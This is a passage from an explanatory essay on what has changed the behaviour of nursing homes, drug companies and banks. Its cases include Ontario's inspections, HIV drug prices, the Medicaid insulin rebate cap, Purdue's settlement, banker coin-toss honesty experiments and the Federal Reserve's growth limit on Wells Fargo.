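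The rule also puts good homes at a disadvantage. A home where 97 percent of residents are satisfied every year has an excellent record but no upward trend, and inspectors were expected to explain to its managers why such a survey was inadequate. A mediocre home that rises from 70 to 80 percent can show progress more easily. Homes also collect the figures themselves or hire the consultants who do, so, like the Gujarat factories that chose their own pollution auditors, they have some opportunity to make their results look better than they are.

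Even so, the researchers thought the change had been worthwhile. Many homes had begun to measure residents' pain with tested scales and to bring in specialists to reduce it. Braithwaite and colleagues judged that homes were improving pain management more effectively than in the 1990s, although inspectors were recording even fewer violations. A count of violations would therefore have been a poor guide to what had happened to residents.

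Blame can also make the figures less accurate. In 2004, residents of a Sydney nursing home were falling often, but staff picked them up and treated them without recording the falls. Some of the staff came from formerly Communist countries and feared that a written record would get them into trouble. From the few records available, the home's quality committee identified unsafe shoes, slippers and socks as one cause. It told families what a safe shoe looks like and encouraged them to give a pair for Father's Day. Because nobody had accused the staff of anything, they became more willing to report falls, and the home could start looking for other causes.

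Managers could not have solved this problem with a bonus for fewer recorded falls, because it would have given staff even more reason to leave falls out of the records. Public condemnation of the home would probably have had the same effect. Solving the problem required information that only the staff had, and they would not provide it until they felt safe.

### When the regulator never gets tougher

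Experience with nursing homes helped shape responsive regulation, in which the regulator tries persuasion before punishment. She first explains the problem to the home. If the home does not improve, she moves to formal orders and fines, and as a last resort she can prosecute or take away its licence. Advocates picture these measures as a pyramid, with the gentlest and most often used at the bottom. Braithwaite and colleagues propose a second pyramid of praise and support for homes that do well. Australia already gave awards, and the researchers once watched three inspectors applaud the staff of a home with perfect compliance.

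The method depends on homes believing that the regulator will move up the pyramid if they ignore it. *How enforcement shapes compliance with legal rules* (Lai, 2024) examines what happens when they don't. Ontario, Canada, has 626 long-term care homes with about 78,000 beds, and 58 percent of the homes are for-profit. Lai interviewed eleven people from homes' associations, advocacy groups, unions and professions such as law. They described a regulator that treated good and bad homes much alike and did not impose tougher measures when problems continued. Lai concluded that inspection and enforcement had little effect on how homes responded to the rules.

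Inspectors had also stopped visiting most homes unless something went wrong. Nearly every home had a comprehensive inspection in each year from 2015 to 2017. Only 329 had one in 2018, and only 27, or about one home in 23, had one in 2019. By then 97 percent of inspections were responses to complaints or serious incidents. A resident with dementia and no visitors is unlikely to complain, so homes with many such residents may have been the least likely to be inspected.

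Lai found that pressure from residents and families was unlikely to improve compliance in Ontario's nursing homes because residents had nowhere else to go, even though the province already published the kind of inspection reports and quality figures for each home that reformers ask for. Under the payment rules Lai describes, the province paid the same basic rate for every bed and adjusted nursing funding according to residents' medical needs. Neither payment depended on how well the home looked after them.

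Eleven interviews are a small basis for judging 626 homes, and Lai did not measure residents' health. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, when Ontario was only beginning to change its rules. A law that took effect in April 2022 allowed larger fines and removed some milder measures, such as asking a home to write a voluntary plan of correction. In February 2023 the government announced that it had hired 156 more inspectors. In Becker's terms, the law raised the fine and the hiring raised the chance of detection. The Australian studies suggest that the extra inspectors may matter more than the larger fines, at least until the regulator shows that it will impose them.

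### Hospitals and insurers

In hospitals, as in nursing homes, nurses do much of the work, patients are often too ill to protect themselves, and staff can hide mistakes if they expect blame for reporting them. Australian inspectors thought that hospitals were much better than nursing homes at tracing a problem to its underlying cause. If the inspectors were right, a hospital should be better able to act on criticism, and less likely to be the incompetent organization that Kagan and Scholz said needed instruction instead of punishment. But a hospital that belongs to a large chain may leave important decisions to executives in another city who never have to meet an inspector.

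Health insurers are further from the conditions under which shaming worked in Australia. The people who set an American insurer's rules for approving treatment rarely meet the patients whose treatment the insurer refuses to approve, and most of the people denouncing them are strangers. After the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, many Americans expressed anger at the whole industry. In June 2025, leading insurers pledged to reform prior authorization, the requirement that doctors get an insurer's approval before giving certain treatments.

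The insurers' pledge followed the anger, but the anger may not have caused it, because insurers also had to consider lawmakers and regulators who could impose stricter rules. An insurer can also keep a pledge of this kind without approving any more treatments. For example, an insurer might receive 1,000 requests for approval and refuse 100 of them. If 300 of the requests are for treatments it always approves, it can stop requiring approval for those treatments and announce a 30 percent cut in paperwork. Doctors save some time, but the insurer still refuses the same 100 requests. To find out whether patients had gained, a regulator would need to count the treatments that insurers refused or delayed and track what happened to the people waiting for them.

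## What has worked on drug companies?

Drug companies are a little easier to study than health insurers because the dates of price cuts, court cases and changes in the law are usually known. The order of events can rule out some explanations for a change, but it cannot prove what caused it.

### The lawsuit against South Africa

Researchers reported at an international conference in 1996 that combinations of antiretroviral drugs could turn HIV infection from a fatal disease into a manageable one. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger et al., 2011) reports that only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV could get treatment in 2000. South Africa, which had more people with HIV than any other country, amended its Medicines Act in 1997 to make cheap drugs easier to obtain. In early 1998, 41 drug companies and their trade association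 sued the government, claiming that the amendments violated the constitution and the World Trade Organization's patent rules.

The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group that demanded HIV treatment, campaigned at home and joined the case by filing a legal brief. Activists also demonstrated from New York to Bangkok, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*. The companies dropped the case in April 2001, after a worldwide outcry.

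They did so before the court had ruled, and no regulator had threatened them with a fine. They may have expected to lose, but this is still good evidence that condemnation can make companies back down. Their retreat is also rather surprising, because the victims were mostly too poor to be the companies' customers, and in the British cases that Armour and colleagues studied, investors did not punish companies for harming outsiders.

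Even with the lawsuit withdrawn, treating patients required lower prices. Under public pressure, five companies had announced discounts for poor countries in May 2000, and by early 2001 brand-name makers' lowest published price for one three-drug combination was about $1,000 a year. Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs (copies of brand-name medicines), then offered the same combination to every country for $350 a year.

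The discounts account for most of the fall in price, but Cipla's generic adds more to the number of patients a clinic can treat. With $1 million a year for drugs, a clinic could treat 100 people at $10,000 each, 1,000 at the discounted brand-name price and about 2,850 at Cipla's price.

Prices fell very unevenly over the following year, although the outrage was international. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* gives the average yearly cost of another combination in five countries.

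| | May 2001 | May 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | $5,182 | $1,339 |
| Brazil | $1,416 | $1,307 |
| El Salvador | $6,251 | $5,583 |
| Haiti | $12,569 | $1,484 |
| Mexico | $3,914 | $3,820 |

The price fell by 88 percent in Haiti and by 2 percent in Mexico. If shame alone had set prices, Mexico's should have fallen more. But other things also differed between countries. The companies limited their discounts to certain countries, and Argentina's currency collapsed in early 2002. Brazil already paid little because some key drugs had no patent there and local firms made them cheaply, as *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* explains.

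Brazil's later negotiations are a better test, because one government bargained over several drugs. The government did best when a generic was on the way, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*. Gilead halved its Brazilian price for tenofovir at about the time Cipla launched a $700 version in 2006. Brazil had less success with atazanavir, for which the World Health Organization had not yet approved a generic.

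By 2008, generics made up 95 percent by volume of the HIV drugs that international donors paid for. Brand-name companies offered poor countries special prices, but these were usually higher than generic prices. *A win-win solution* cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases between 2002 and 2007, in which the special prices were 23 to 498 percent above the generic price for 15 of 18 drugs.

Competition therefore seems responsible for most of the affordable supply, and India's 1970 patent law, which did not allow patents on medicines themselves, made that competition possible. But Cipla could sell only where governments were willing to buy, and the companies had sued to stop one government from seeking cheaper drugs. The campaign ended that lawsuit and helped to change the minds of donors and United Nations agencies, many of which had argued for spending the money on prevention instead. Donors'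 money mattered because few African patients could have paid even $350 themselves.

### Paying companies to supply the poor

Competition can also push prices so low that manufacturers lose money on a drug and eventually stop making it. Nakakeeto and Elliott (2013), in *Antiretrovirals for low income countries*, estimated that Indian companies could make a profit on only one of 13 HIV formulations at the prices poor countries paid in 2010 and 2012. The companies' true costs may have been lower than estimated, since they kept selling the drugs.

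An advance market commitment is one way to make supplying the poor profitable. Donors promise to pay extra for a product that does not yet exist in sufficient quantity, if poor countries order it. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $300 million, each dose costs $2 to make, and poor countries can pay $3. A company that sells 100 million doses earns only $100 million towards the factory, so it does not build one. If donors add $3 to the price of each dose, the company earns $400 million and builds it. In return, it must promise to sell later doses for $3.

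In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer became the first suppliers, and the vaccines reached poor countries much sooner after rich ones than new vaccines usually had. But both companies had already developed their vaccines for rich markets, so the scheme is evidence that a promised price can get factories built, but little evidence about whether it can produce an invention. Critics also thought that donors had overpaid, which donors could not easily check because only the companies knew what a dose cost them. In the example, if the factory really cost $150 million, donors would be giving away most of the extra money.

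In 2007 the US Congress created the priority review voucher, which costs donors nothing. A company that wins US approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for a faster review of any other drug. The target for the faster review is about six months instead of ten. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, four extra months on the market bring in about $333 million. The company can also sell the voucher instead of using it.

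The scheme's weakness is that it rewards companies for approval, even if the drug is already used in other countries or never reaches the people who need it. Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug that patients outside the United States had been taking for years. In 2014, Knight Therapeutics earned one for miltefosine, an older treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, and sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million. Both companies followed the rules. Congress had tied the voucher to the step it could measure, the mistake that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned against.

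### Why insulin became cheaper

Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi make almost all the insulin that Americans use. Congress repeatedly investigated their prices, but the prices kept rising. Dickson, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) found in *Estimated Changes in Insulin Prices and Discounts* that the average list price of long-acting insulin rose from $13.45 per 100 units in 2012 to $29.15 in 2019.

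In March 2023, all three companies announced price cuts, with Lilly promising to take 70 percent off Humalog, Novo Nordisk 75 percent off Novolog and Sanofi 78 percent off Lantus. AIS Health's *Eli Lilly Cuts Out-of-Pocket Insulin Costs, But Net Impact May Vary* reports that President Biden called Lilly's announcement "a big deal". The cuts followed years of criticism, but they mostly took effect on or shortly before 1 January 2024, when a change to Medicaid's rebates would have made the old prices expensive for the companies.

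A drug company that sells to Medicaid has to pay back part of the price. The rebate has a basic part, usually 23.1 percent of the price, and a second part that takes back any increase above inflation. If P is the current price and B is the original price adjusted for inflation, a company whose price has outrun inflation pays

0.231P + (P − B)

and keeps

B − 0.231P

Each dollar added to the price therefore costs the company 23.1 cents on each sale to Medicaid. But until the end of 2023, the total rebate was capped at the price. A company that had reached the cap earned nothing from Medicaid but could keep raising its price for everyone else at no extra cost. All four leading insulins studied in *Assessment of Commercial and Mandatory Discounts in the Gross-to-Net Bubble* reached the cap between 2012 and 2019.

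Suppose a vial costs $275 and its inflation-adjusted starting price is $35. The last column of the table uses $66, which CBS News gives as the new list price of a vial of Humalog.

| | $275 with the cap | $275 without the cap | $66 without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rebate | $63.50 | $63.50 | $15.25 |
| Inflation rebate | $211.50 | $240.00 | $31.00 |
| Company keeps | $0 | −$28.50 | $19.75 |

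Without the cap, the company would pay Medicaid a net $28.50 per vial. If it cuts the price to $66, it earns $19.75 per vial instead. Apart from pharmacies' charges, Medicaid pays what the company keeps, so in this example Medicaid pays more for insulin after the celebrated price cut than it did under the cap.

The actual formula can cost companies more. Under the statute, published on govinfo, the basic rebate is the greater of 23.1 percent of the average price that wholesalers pay and the gap between that price and the company's "best price", which is, with some exceptions, the lowest price any other American buyer gets. If one private insurer pays $100 for the $275 vial, the basic rebate becomes $175 and the company loses $140 on each sale. Dayen, in the *American Prospect*, put the potential loss at up to $150 a vial. Analysts expected the change to cost Lilly an extra $430 million and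 Novo Nordisk $350 million in 2024 if they kept their old prices, according to KFF's *What Are the Implications of the Recent Elimination of the Medicaid Prescription* (2024).

Medicaid bought only about 9 percent of this insulin, but the companies cut the list price for everyone because few large buyers were paying it. Insurers negotiate confidential discounts, which Dickson and colleagues estimate had reached 65 percent for long-acting insulin by 2019. The 2023 cuts brought list prices down to roughly what insurers had already been paying in 2019, so the companies gave up little.

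Competition explains those discounts better than the Medicaid formula does. The discounted price of long-acting insulin rose to $15.88 per 100 units in 2014. Three new products entered the market in 2015, and by 2019 the discounted price had fallen to $10.27. Older human insulins had no new competitors, and their discounted price rose by about 9 percent a year over the whole period.

*Impact of Recent US Pricing Policy on the Price of Diabetes Drugs*, a conference abstract, credits a different law, which limited what Medicare patients pay for insulin to $35 a month. It reports that five insulins became 65 to 78 percent cheaper in January 2024, while the prices of other diabetes drugs fell by only 1 to 1.5 percent. But insulins were also among the drugs most exposed to the Medicaid change, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two laws. The Medicare limit also gave manufacturers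 no direct reason to lower list prices, because it applies only to the patient's share and the insurer pays the rest. It may better explain why Lilly and Sanofi offered similar $35 limits to many other patients.

Condemnation is the explanation that fits the timing worst, because list prices more than doubled while politicians were denouncing them. Anger over prices may still have helped persuade Congress to remove the cap in 2021. It may also have made the companies more eager to present a profitable decision as generous.

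The new formula has had side effects. GlaxoSmithKline stopped selling Flovent, an asthma inhaler that young children can use, and offered a generic version with a lower list price. KFF warned that some Medicaid patients might have to change prescriptions or wait for approval. Companies may also launch new drugs at higher prices, since the inflation rebate takes back only later increases. *Health Equity Considerations for Children With Type 1 Diabetes*, an editorial, complained that patients had not seen substantial savings. Those who had been paying the list price, such as the uninsured, had the most to gain.

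### Threatening tariffs

In 2025, the Trump administration accused drug companies of charging Americans far more than patients in other rich countries, and threatened heavy tariffs on imported medicines. Pfizer made the first deal in September. It promised lower prices for Medicaid and for some patients who pay cash, and in return got three years' relief from the tariffs. Most of the other large companies the administration had approached made deals over the following months.

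The administration combined an accusation with a large financial threat, so even a clear fall in prices would not show which one had worked. Announced discounts are also poor evidence that prices have fallen. Suppose a drug has a list price of $1,000 in America and costs $400 abroad. If rebates have already reduced Medicaid's price to $450, matching the foreign price saves Medicaid $50, not $600. Rebates of that size are realistic, since they cut Medicaid's drug spending by more than half in every year from 2017 to 2022. Outsiders cannot easily check the savings on a particular drug, because the companies' average prices and rebates are confidential.

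### Fines for illegal marketing

American prosecutors have punished drug companies for decades. Arnold and colleagues (2020) studied penalties among 26 large companies from 2003 to 2016. According to UNC Charlotte's summary, *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices*, 85 percent of the companies paid penalties, totaling more than $33 billion, and most had broken the law for four years or longer. The most common offences were pricing violations, kickbacks and off-label marketing, which means promoting a drug for unapproved uses.

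The penalties exceeded 1 percent of revenue at only four companies, according to the extract in *Cheap crime* (2020), a blog post. But penalties should be compared with the gain from the illegal conduct, which outsiders rarely know, rather than with a company's total revenue. *Harmful Marketing* cites an estimate that Merck made at least $2 billion from Vioxx, a painkiller, after paying all the penalties and settlements, though some of that money presumably came from lawful sales.

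Repeat offending is more direct evidence that the penalties were too weak. In 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over its promotion of four drugs, which the Justice Department called its largest health-care fraud settlement. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that the sum was reportedly less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales. The company also signed an agreement with the government to prevent further offences, although it had already signed three such agreements before.

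Penalties varied widely between companies, however. GlaxoSmithKline had 27, Allergan had one and four companies had none. In *Most big pharma firms broke law in last decade*, Arnold told The Medical Republic that "Big Pharma is not a monolith" and attributed the differences to leadership. If he is right, companies under the same laws made different choices, which fines alone do not easily explain. Alternatively, some companies may have sold products with fewer opportunities for illegal marketing.

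Fines in Europe have been much smaller. In Sweden, the industry's own watchdog raised its standard fine for misleading advertisements from €1,100 to between €4,500 and €15,800, and the number of rulings against companies did not fall. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* puts the fines for antidepressant advertisements between 1994 and 2003 at 0.009 percent of sales. Even the increased fines were tiny, so these results do not show that larger fines don't work. The watchdog had been condemning the companies as well as fining them. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* found that many companies in Sweden and Britain offended repeatedly, and some ignored rulings against them.

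US federal penalties against drug companies fell from $8.7 billion in 2012 and 2013 to $2.4 billion in the next two years, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen reported in Fortune (2016). As with nursing-home fines, the totals alone do not show whether conduct improved. Public Citizen called for larger penalties and possible prison sentences.

### Purdue and the Sacklers

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing the drug falsely as less addictive than its rivals. In a second plea deal, in 2020, it admitted that it had since paid doctors to prescribe its drugs and misled the government about its efforts to keep them off the black market.

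The first conviction did not stop the owners from making money. AP reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) that members of the Sackler family received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went to taxes for the business.

The consulting firm McKinsey also kept helping Purdue sell more OxyContin. In 2009, it told Purdue that the tactics it recommended could add up to $400 million to yearly OxyContin sales. In 2017, it suggested paying distributors a rebate for every overdose attributable to pills they had sold. McKinsey later paid $573 million to settle investigations, without admitting wrongdoing. In Chicago Booth Review's *When the Profit Motive Kills* (2021), the writer Anand Giridharadas, who once worked at McKinsey, described its advice as "treating a moral crisis as a tactical challenge".

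This is a strong argument for condemnation. A consultant who can enter an overdose in a spreadsheet as a cost can do the same with a fine, and will recommend stopping only if the fine is large enough. Somebody in the room had to say that the plan was monstrous. Luigi Zingales, an economist who co-hosts the programme, complained that McKinsey had disregarded the rule against killing, though he had no objection to consultants who help companies make profits within society's basic rules.

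By the time the government caught up with Purdue, the company was judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, meaning it could not pay for the harm it had caused. Plaintiffs who named a sum sought more than $40 trillion in total. That figure is fanciful, but Purdue could not have covered any plausible estimate of the harm. In April 2026, federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed a $3.5 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture. The Justice Department had agreed to collect only $225 million so that the rest of the company's assets could go to its creditors, mostly state and local governments (Reuters, *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement*, 2026).

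Prosecutors charged no individual in the second case. Arleo had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, and she said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". Many of the bereaved relatives and former patients who spoke at the hearing asked her to reject the deal.

The Sacklers ended up paying more than they had first offered. A 2021 bankruptcy plan required $4.3 billion from the family and protected them from further lawsuits. Eight states and the District of Columbia objected, and the courts eventually threw the plan out. Under the settlement that took effect on 1 May 2026, the family will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. The family had to offer more because the courts would not force the states to give up their claims. Public anger may also have helped, since it gave elected officials a reason to hold out. In *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue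 Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026), Connecticut Attorney General William Tong spoke of "blood money" and "callous greed".

The settlement also replaced Purdue with a new company, Knoa Pharma, whose managers have different incentives. A nonprofit foundation owns Knoa, and any surplus goes to the foundation and to governments to address the opioid crisis. Knoa may not market its opioids, lobby, or base anyone's pay on opioid sales, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*, and an independent monitor checks compliance. It is too early to know how well these rules work, and they came after an epidemic that AP links to more than 900,000 American deaths since 1999.

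The Sackler family is deeply disgraced. The settlement bars them from selling opioids in the United States, and they have agreed not to object if museums remove their name. In October 2026, a bankruptcy judge ruled that members of the family had broken the settlement by fighting in state court over a property in Connecticut (Geoghegan, *Judge Backs Purdue Trusts, Orders Sackler Filings Withdrawn*, 2026). Later that month, the judge refused to halt the sale of a mansion there belonging to Richard Sackler, Purdue's former president, and his wife. The proceeds will go towards the settlement (Colliander, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, 2026). In Law360's *Bitter Pill*, the trustees handling the settlement complain that Sackler will not move out. Braithwaite's theory would predict little cooperation from people so disgraced, but a wish to keep their property would explain their behavior just as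 well.

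## What has worked on banks?

After the 2008 financial crisis, some people blamed dishonest bankers and others blamed the bonuses that banks paid them. Each explanation implies a different remedy. Changing the bonus formula won't do much good if banks are full of dishonest people, nor will teaching ethics to staff who are rewarded for misleading customers.

### Tossing coins at work

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether thinking about their work made bank employees less honest. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked about half of them questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for. The others answered questions about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. They knew whether heads or tails would win, and each winning toss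 could earn them about $20. Someone who lied about every losing toss could claim about $200, and nobody could prove it. But a group of honest people would win about half their tosses, so a group that reports many more wins probably includes some liars.

The table gives the percentage of tosses that people reported as wins. The bankers' figures appear in the University of Chicago Magazine (2015). *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (Collins, 2022) takes the others from the study's supplementary material.

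| | Neutral questions | Questions about work or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank employees | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Other professionals | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students | 57.9% | 56.4% |

A rate of 58.2 percent implies that bankers who had been thinking about work reported about one in six losing tosses as wins. Both groups of bankers could earn the same money by lying, so a larger reward cannot explain the difference. Cohn and colleagues blamed the industry's unwritten norms. Yet PBS reported that employees who had been at the bank for more than ten years cheated less than newer ones. That doesn't fit well with the theory that a bank's culture gradually corrupts its employees, though perhaps the worst cheats leave or get caught.

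Collins points out that the only group in the table that looks honest is the bankers who had answered questions about their leisure, so the same numbers could support the claim that bankers are unusually honest in their spare time. He believes neither interpretation and thinks the differences are mostly chance. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, suggests instead that reminding bankers of their work may have made them more competitive, because people were paid for their wins only if they matched or beat a randomly chosen colleague.

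In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran the same task with 1,282 people, including 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Some bankers lied, but those who had been thinking about work did not lie significantly more than the others. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that they also behaved no differently when the winnings went to charity.

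Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. They expected that only banks confident in their own culture had volunteered. In their published reply, Cohn and colleagues added that a third of the participants had heard of the original experiment, and that ordinary commercial banks may have a different culture from banks that also trade and manage investments.

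These experiments provide little evidence that bankers are dishonest by character. The evidence that their workplaces make them dishonest is also weak, although answering a few questions about work is a poor substitute for spending months in an office where everyone cheats.

### An oath for every banker

A summary of the University of Zurich's 2014 experiment mentions a professional oath for bankers, like the one doctors take, as a possible way to change the industry's norms, but notes that nobody had yet tested whether such an oath works. The Netherlands nevertheless required everyone who worked at a Dutch bank, about 90,000 people, to take one from 2015, promising to act with integrity and to put customers' interests first.

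The oath comes with a disciplinary body that can reprimand a banker, fine her up to €25,000 or ban her from the industry for up to three years. It therefore combines moral condemnation with a financial incentive and applies both to an individual, who cannot pass the fine on to shareholders. This addresses the problem raised by Sooy's experiment, where an admission of fault affected managers who made it personally but not those whose firm made it.

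Supporters can argue that an oath gives a junior employee a reason to cite for refusing when her manager asks her to sell a bad product. Critics can reply that people who have to swear an oath to keep their jobs may treat it as paperwork, like the nursing homes that wrote pointless goals into care plans. The employee would also have to resist a sales target that the bank could abolish.

A fall in misconduct after 2015 would not show that the bankers' oath worked. The Netherlands also limited most bankers' bonuses to 20 percent of their salary that year, and everyone had to take the oath, so there was no group of unsworn Dutch bankers to compare them with. A better test would be to remind a random half of a bank's advisers of their oath before they see customers, then compare the two groups' advice.

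### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, shows how a reward can produce dishonesty on a scale that would be hard to explain by bad character. In 1998 it began pushing harder to sell more products to existing customers, so that someone with a current account would also have a savings account, a credit card and so on. Managers set targets for the number of products sold and put heavy pressure on staff to meet them.

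Many employees met their sales targets by cheating. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil* reports that the bank admitted staff had forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' permission. They moved customers' money into these accounts to make them look active, which people inside the bank called "simulated funding". They also changed customers' contact details so that the bank could not reach them with satisfaction surveys, which should have exposed the cheating.

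Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this when a bank rewards the number of accounts and cannot easily measure whether customers want them. But the leaders of the retail business knew about the practices by 2002. An internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004, and another said in 2005 that it was "spiraling out of control". The leaders kept the targets and told the board that the trouble came from individual wrongdoers.

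The bank punished those individuals by dismissing about 5,300 employees over five years, most of them fairly junior, but it kept the targets in place for their replacements. A bank can go on blaming tellers for forging signatures indefinitely if it keeps the targets that make forgery attractive.

In September 2016, regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined Wells Fargo $185 million over roughly 1.5 million unauthorized accounts, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. The bank earned more than $20 billion a year, so the fine equaled about three days of profit. Within a week it announced that it would abolish sales targets in its branches. The chief executive resigned the following month, after senators berated him at a hearing. Fear of losing customers and of further investigations probably explains these changes, since the fine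 was too small to do so. Public condemnation seems to have ended within weeks a practice that had continued through 14 years of internal warnings.

### A penalty that lasts until the repair

Abolishing the targets did not repair the bank's weak controls, and more scandals followed. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 assets of $1.95 trillion. The limit would remain until the bank improved its governance and risk management and an outside reviewer checked the work. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) also announced that the bank would replace four directors. The Federal Reserve's chair, Janet Yellen, condemned the bank's "pervasive and persistent misconduct", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over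 sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018).

*Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected the limit to reduce its profit by $300 million to $400 million that year. Executives thought they could finish the repairs in about a year. Both estimates were too low. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt) put the missed profits at more than $36 billion after seven years. That is about 12 times the bank's $3 billion settlement with the Justice Department and the securities regulator, but it assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown like its main competitors. Other large American banks grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent over the period, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

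A growth limit gives a bank a financial reason to make repairs, whereas a bank that has already paid a fine gets nothing back by making them. Suppose the repairs cost $2 billion. Under the limit, the bank loses about $5 billion for each year of delay, so the repairs pay for themselves if they end the limit five months sooner. But the incentive depends on what the bank expects delay to cost. At the $350 million a year that Wells Fargo first predicted, the same repairs would have had to end the limit almost six years sooner to break even. This may partly explain why progress was slow at first.

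The repairs were also bigger than anyone had realized. Levitt describes a manager who looked into a complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system to ensure that staff processed deposits promptly. It had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps, and it hired thousands of people to oversee risks. An executive who fixed a problem went before a panel that scored the work from 1 to 100 and sent it back if the score was too low. The bank and the regulator spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy.

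The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, the bank calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them before reaching the limit. The Federal Reserve agreed to an exception, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million in loans when the first $349 billion of government money ran out.

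The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit in June 2025, and Wells Fargo (2025) celebrated by giving every full-time employee an award worth $2,000. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its order in March 2026 after a second outside review, and said the repair work had taken "nearly a decade".

The limit got a large bank to rebuild its controls, which fines had not done. Its effect on harm is less clear, because the conditions concerned governance and procedures, not the number of customers the bank mistreated, and regulators kept finding other problems in the meantime. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, House Financial Services Committee Democrats mention that the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the bank $35 million for failing to act in the interest of investment clients. The scandal had also changed the bank's management and reputation, so the limit deserves only part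 of the credit for the improvements. Levitt reports that staff talked most about removing the "black mark" that hurt morale and made dealing with clients harder.

Other banks seem to fear the same treatment. In October 2024, an analyst asked the chief executive of Citigroup whether her bank was under a secret limit. Her first answer was vague, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5 percent by the time she denied that there was one.

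### Fines on repeat offenders

Most banks that break the law pay a fine. *Ethics vs. Ethos in US and UK Megabanking* (Kane, 2016) reports $150 billion in fines on ten large banks between 2009 and 2015, more than $60 billion of it for lying to clients. If only the size of a fine mattered, these banks should have become very careful.

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) covers American prosecutions of publicly traded companies, in banking and every other industry, between 2001 and 2018. Of 272 companies, 51 faced prosecution more than once, including Barclays, JPMorgan and UBS. These repeat offenders paid larger fines on average than the rest, but they were also far larger companies.

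| | Repeat offenders | One-time offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average fine | $256 million | $122 million |
| As a share of assets | 0.22% | 16.84% |
| As a share of revenue | 0.55% | 19.28% |
| As a share of market value | 0.42% | 19.67% |

Fines also became smaller relative to a company's size after its first offence. HSBC paid a record $1.9 billion in 2012 after admitting that it had helped drug cartels launder money. It later paid $110 million over currency-market fraud, and then $192 million for helping Americans evade tax. Prosecutors charged no individuals in the two later cases, and each time they agreed not to prosecute the bank if it met their conditions.

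Lund and Sarin infer that fines are too small to deter the largest companies. Measuring fines against assets makes them look too small for banks, because most of a bank's assets are loans funded with other people's money. The $3 billion settlement was about 0.16 percent of Wells Fargo's assets but about 15 percent of its 2019 profit. The comparisons with revenue and market value avoid this problem and show much the same pattern. However, large companies could be repeat offenders even if fines worked equally well on companies of every size, because they have more employees who might break the law and prosecutors may pursue famous companies more eagerly.

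The study also found that reports of misconduct had risen, including consumer complaints and banks' own reports of suspicious transactions involving insiders. Lund and Sarin argue that people learning where to complain would not alone explain the rise in complaints, because mortgage complaints fell after July 2016 while other kinds rose. A response, *Building Better Compliance*, praises the work but notes that counts of prosecutions partly reflect prosecutors' choices.

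Prosecutors sometimes also require a company to accept an outside monitor or regular audits. Repeat offenders were as likely as other companies to have had such a requirement, so it had no obvious effect on reoffending. The growth limit at Wells Fargo also relied on outside reviewers, but the bank could not resume growing until both the reviewers and the Federal Reserve were satisfied.

### Making bankers pay

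Lund and Sarin want prosecutors to pursue more executives, because shareholders pay a company's fines. Only about a third of the settlements that American prosecutors reached with companies between 2001 and 2014 involved charges against any individual, and most of those charged were junior.

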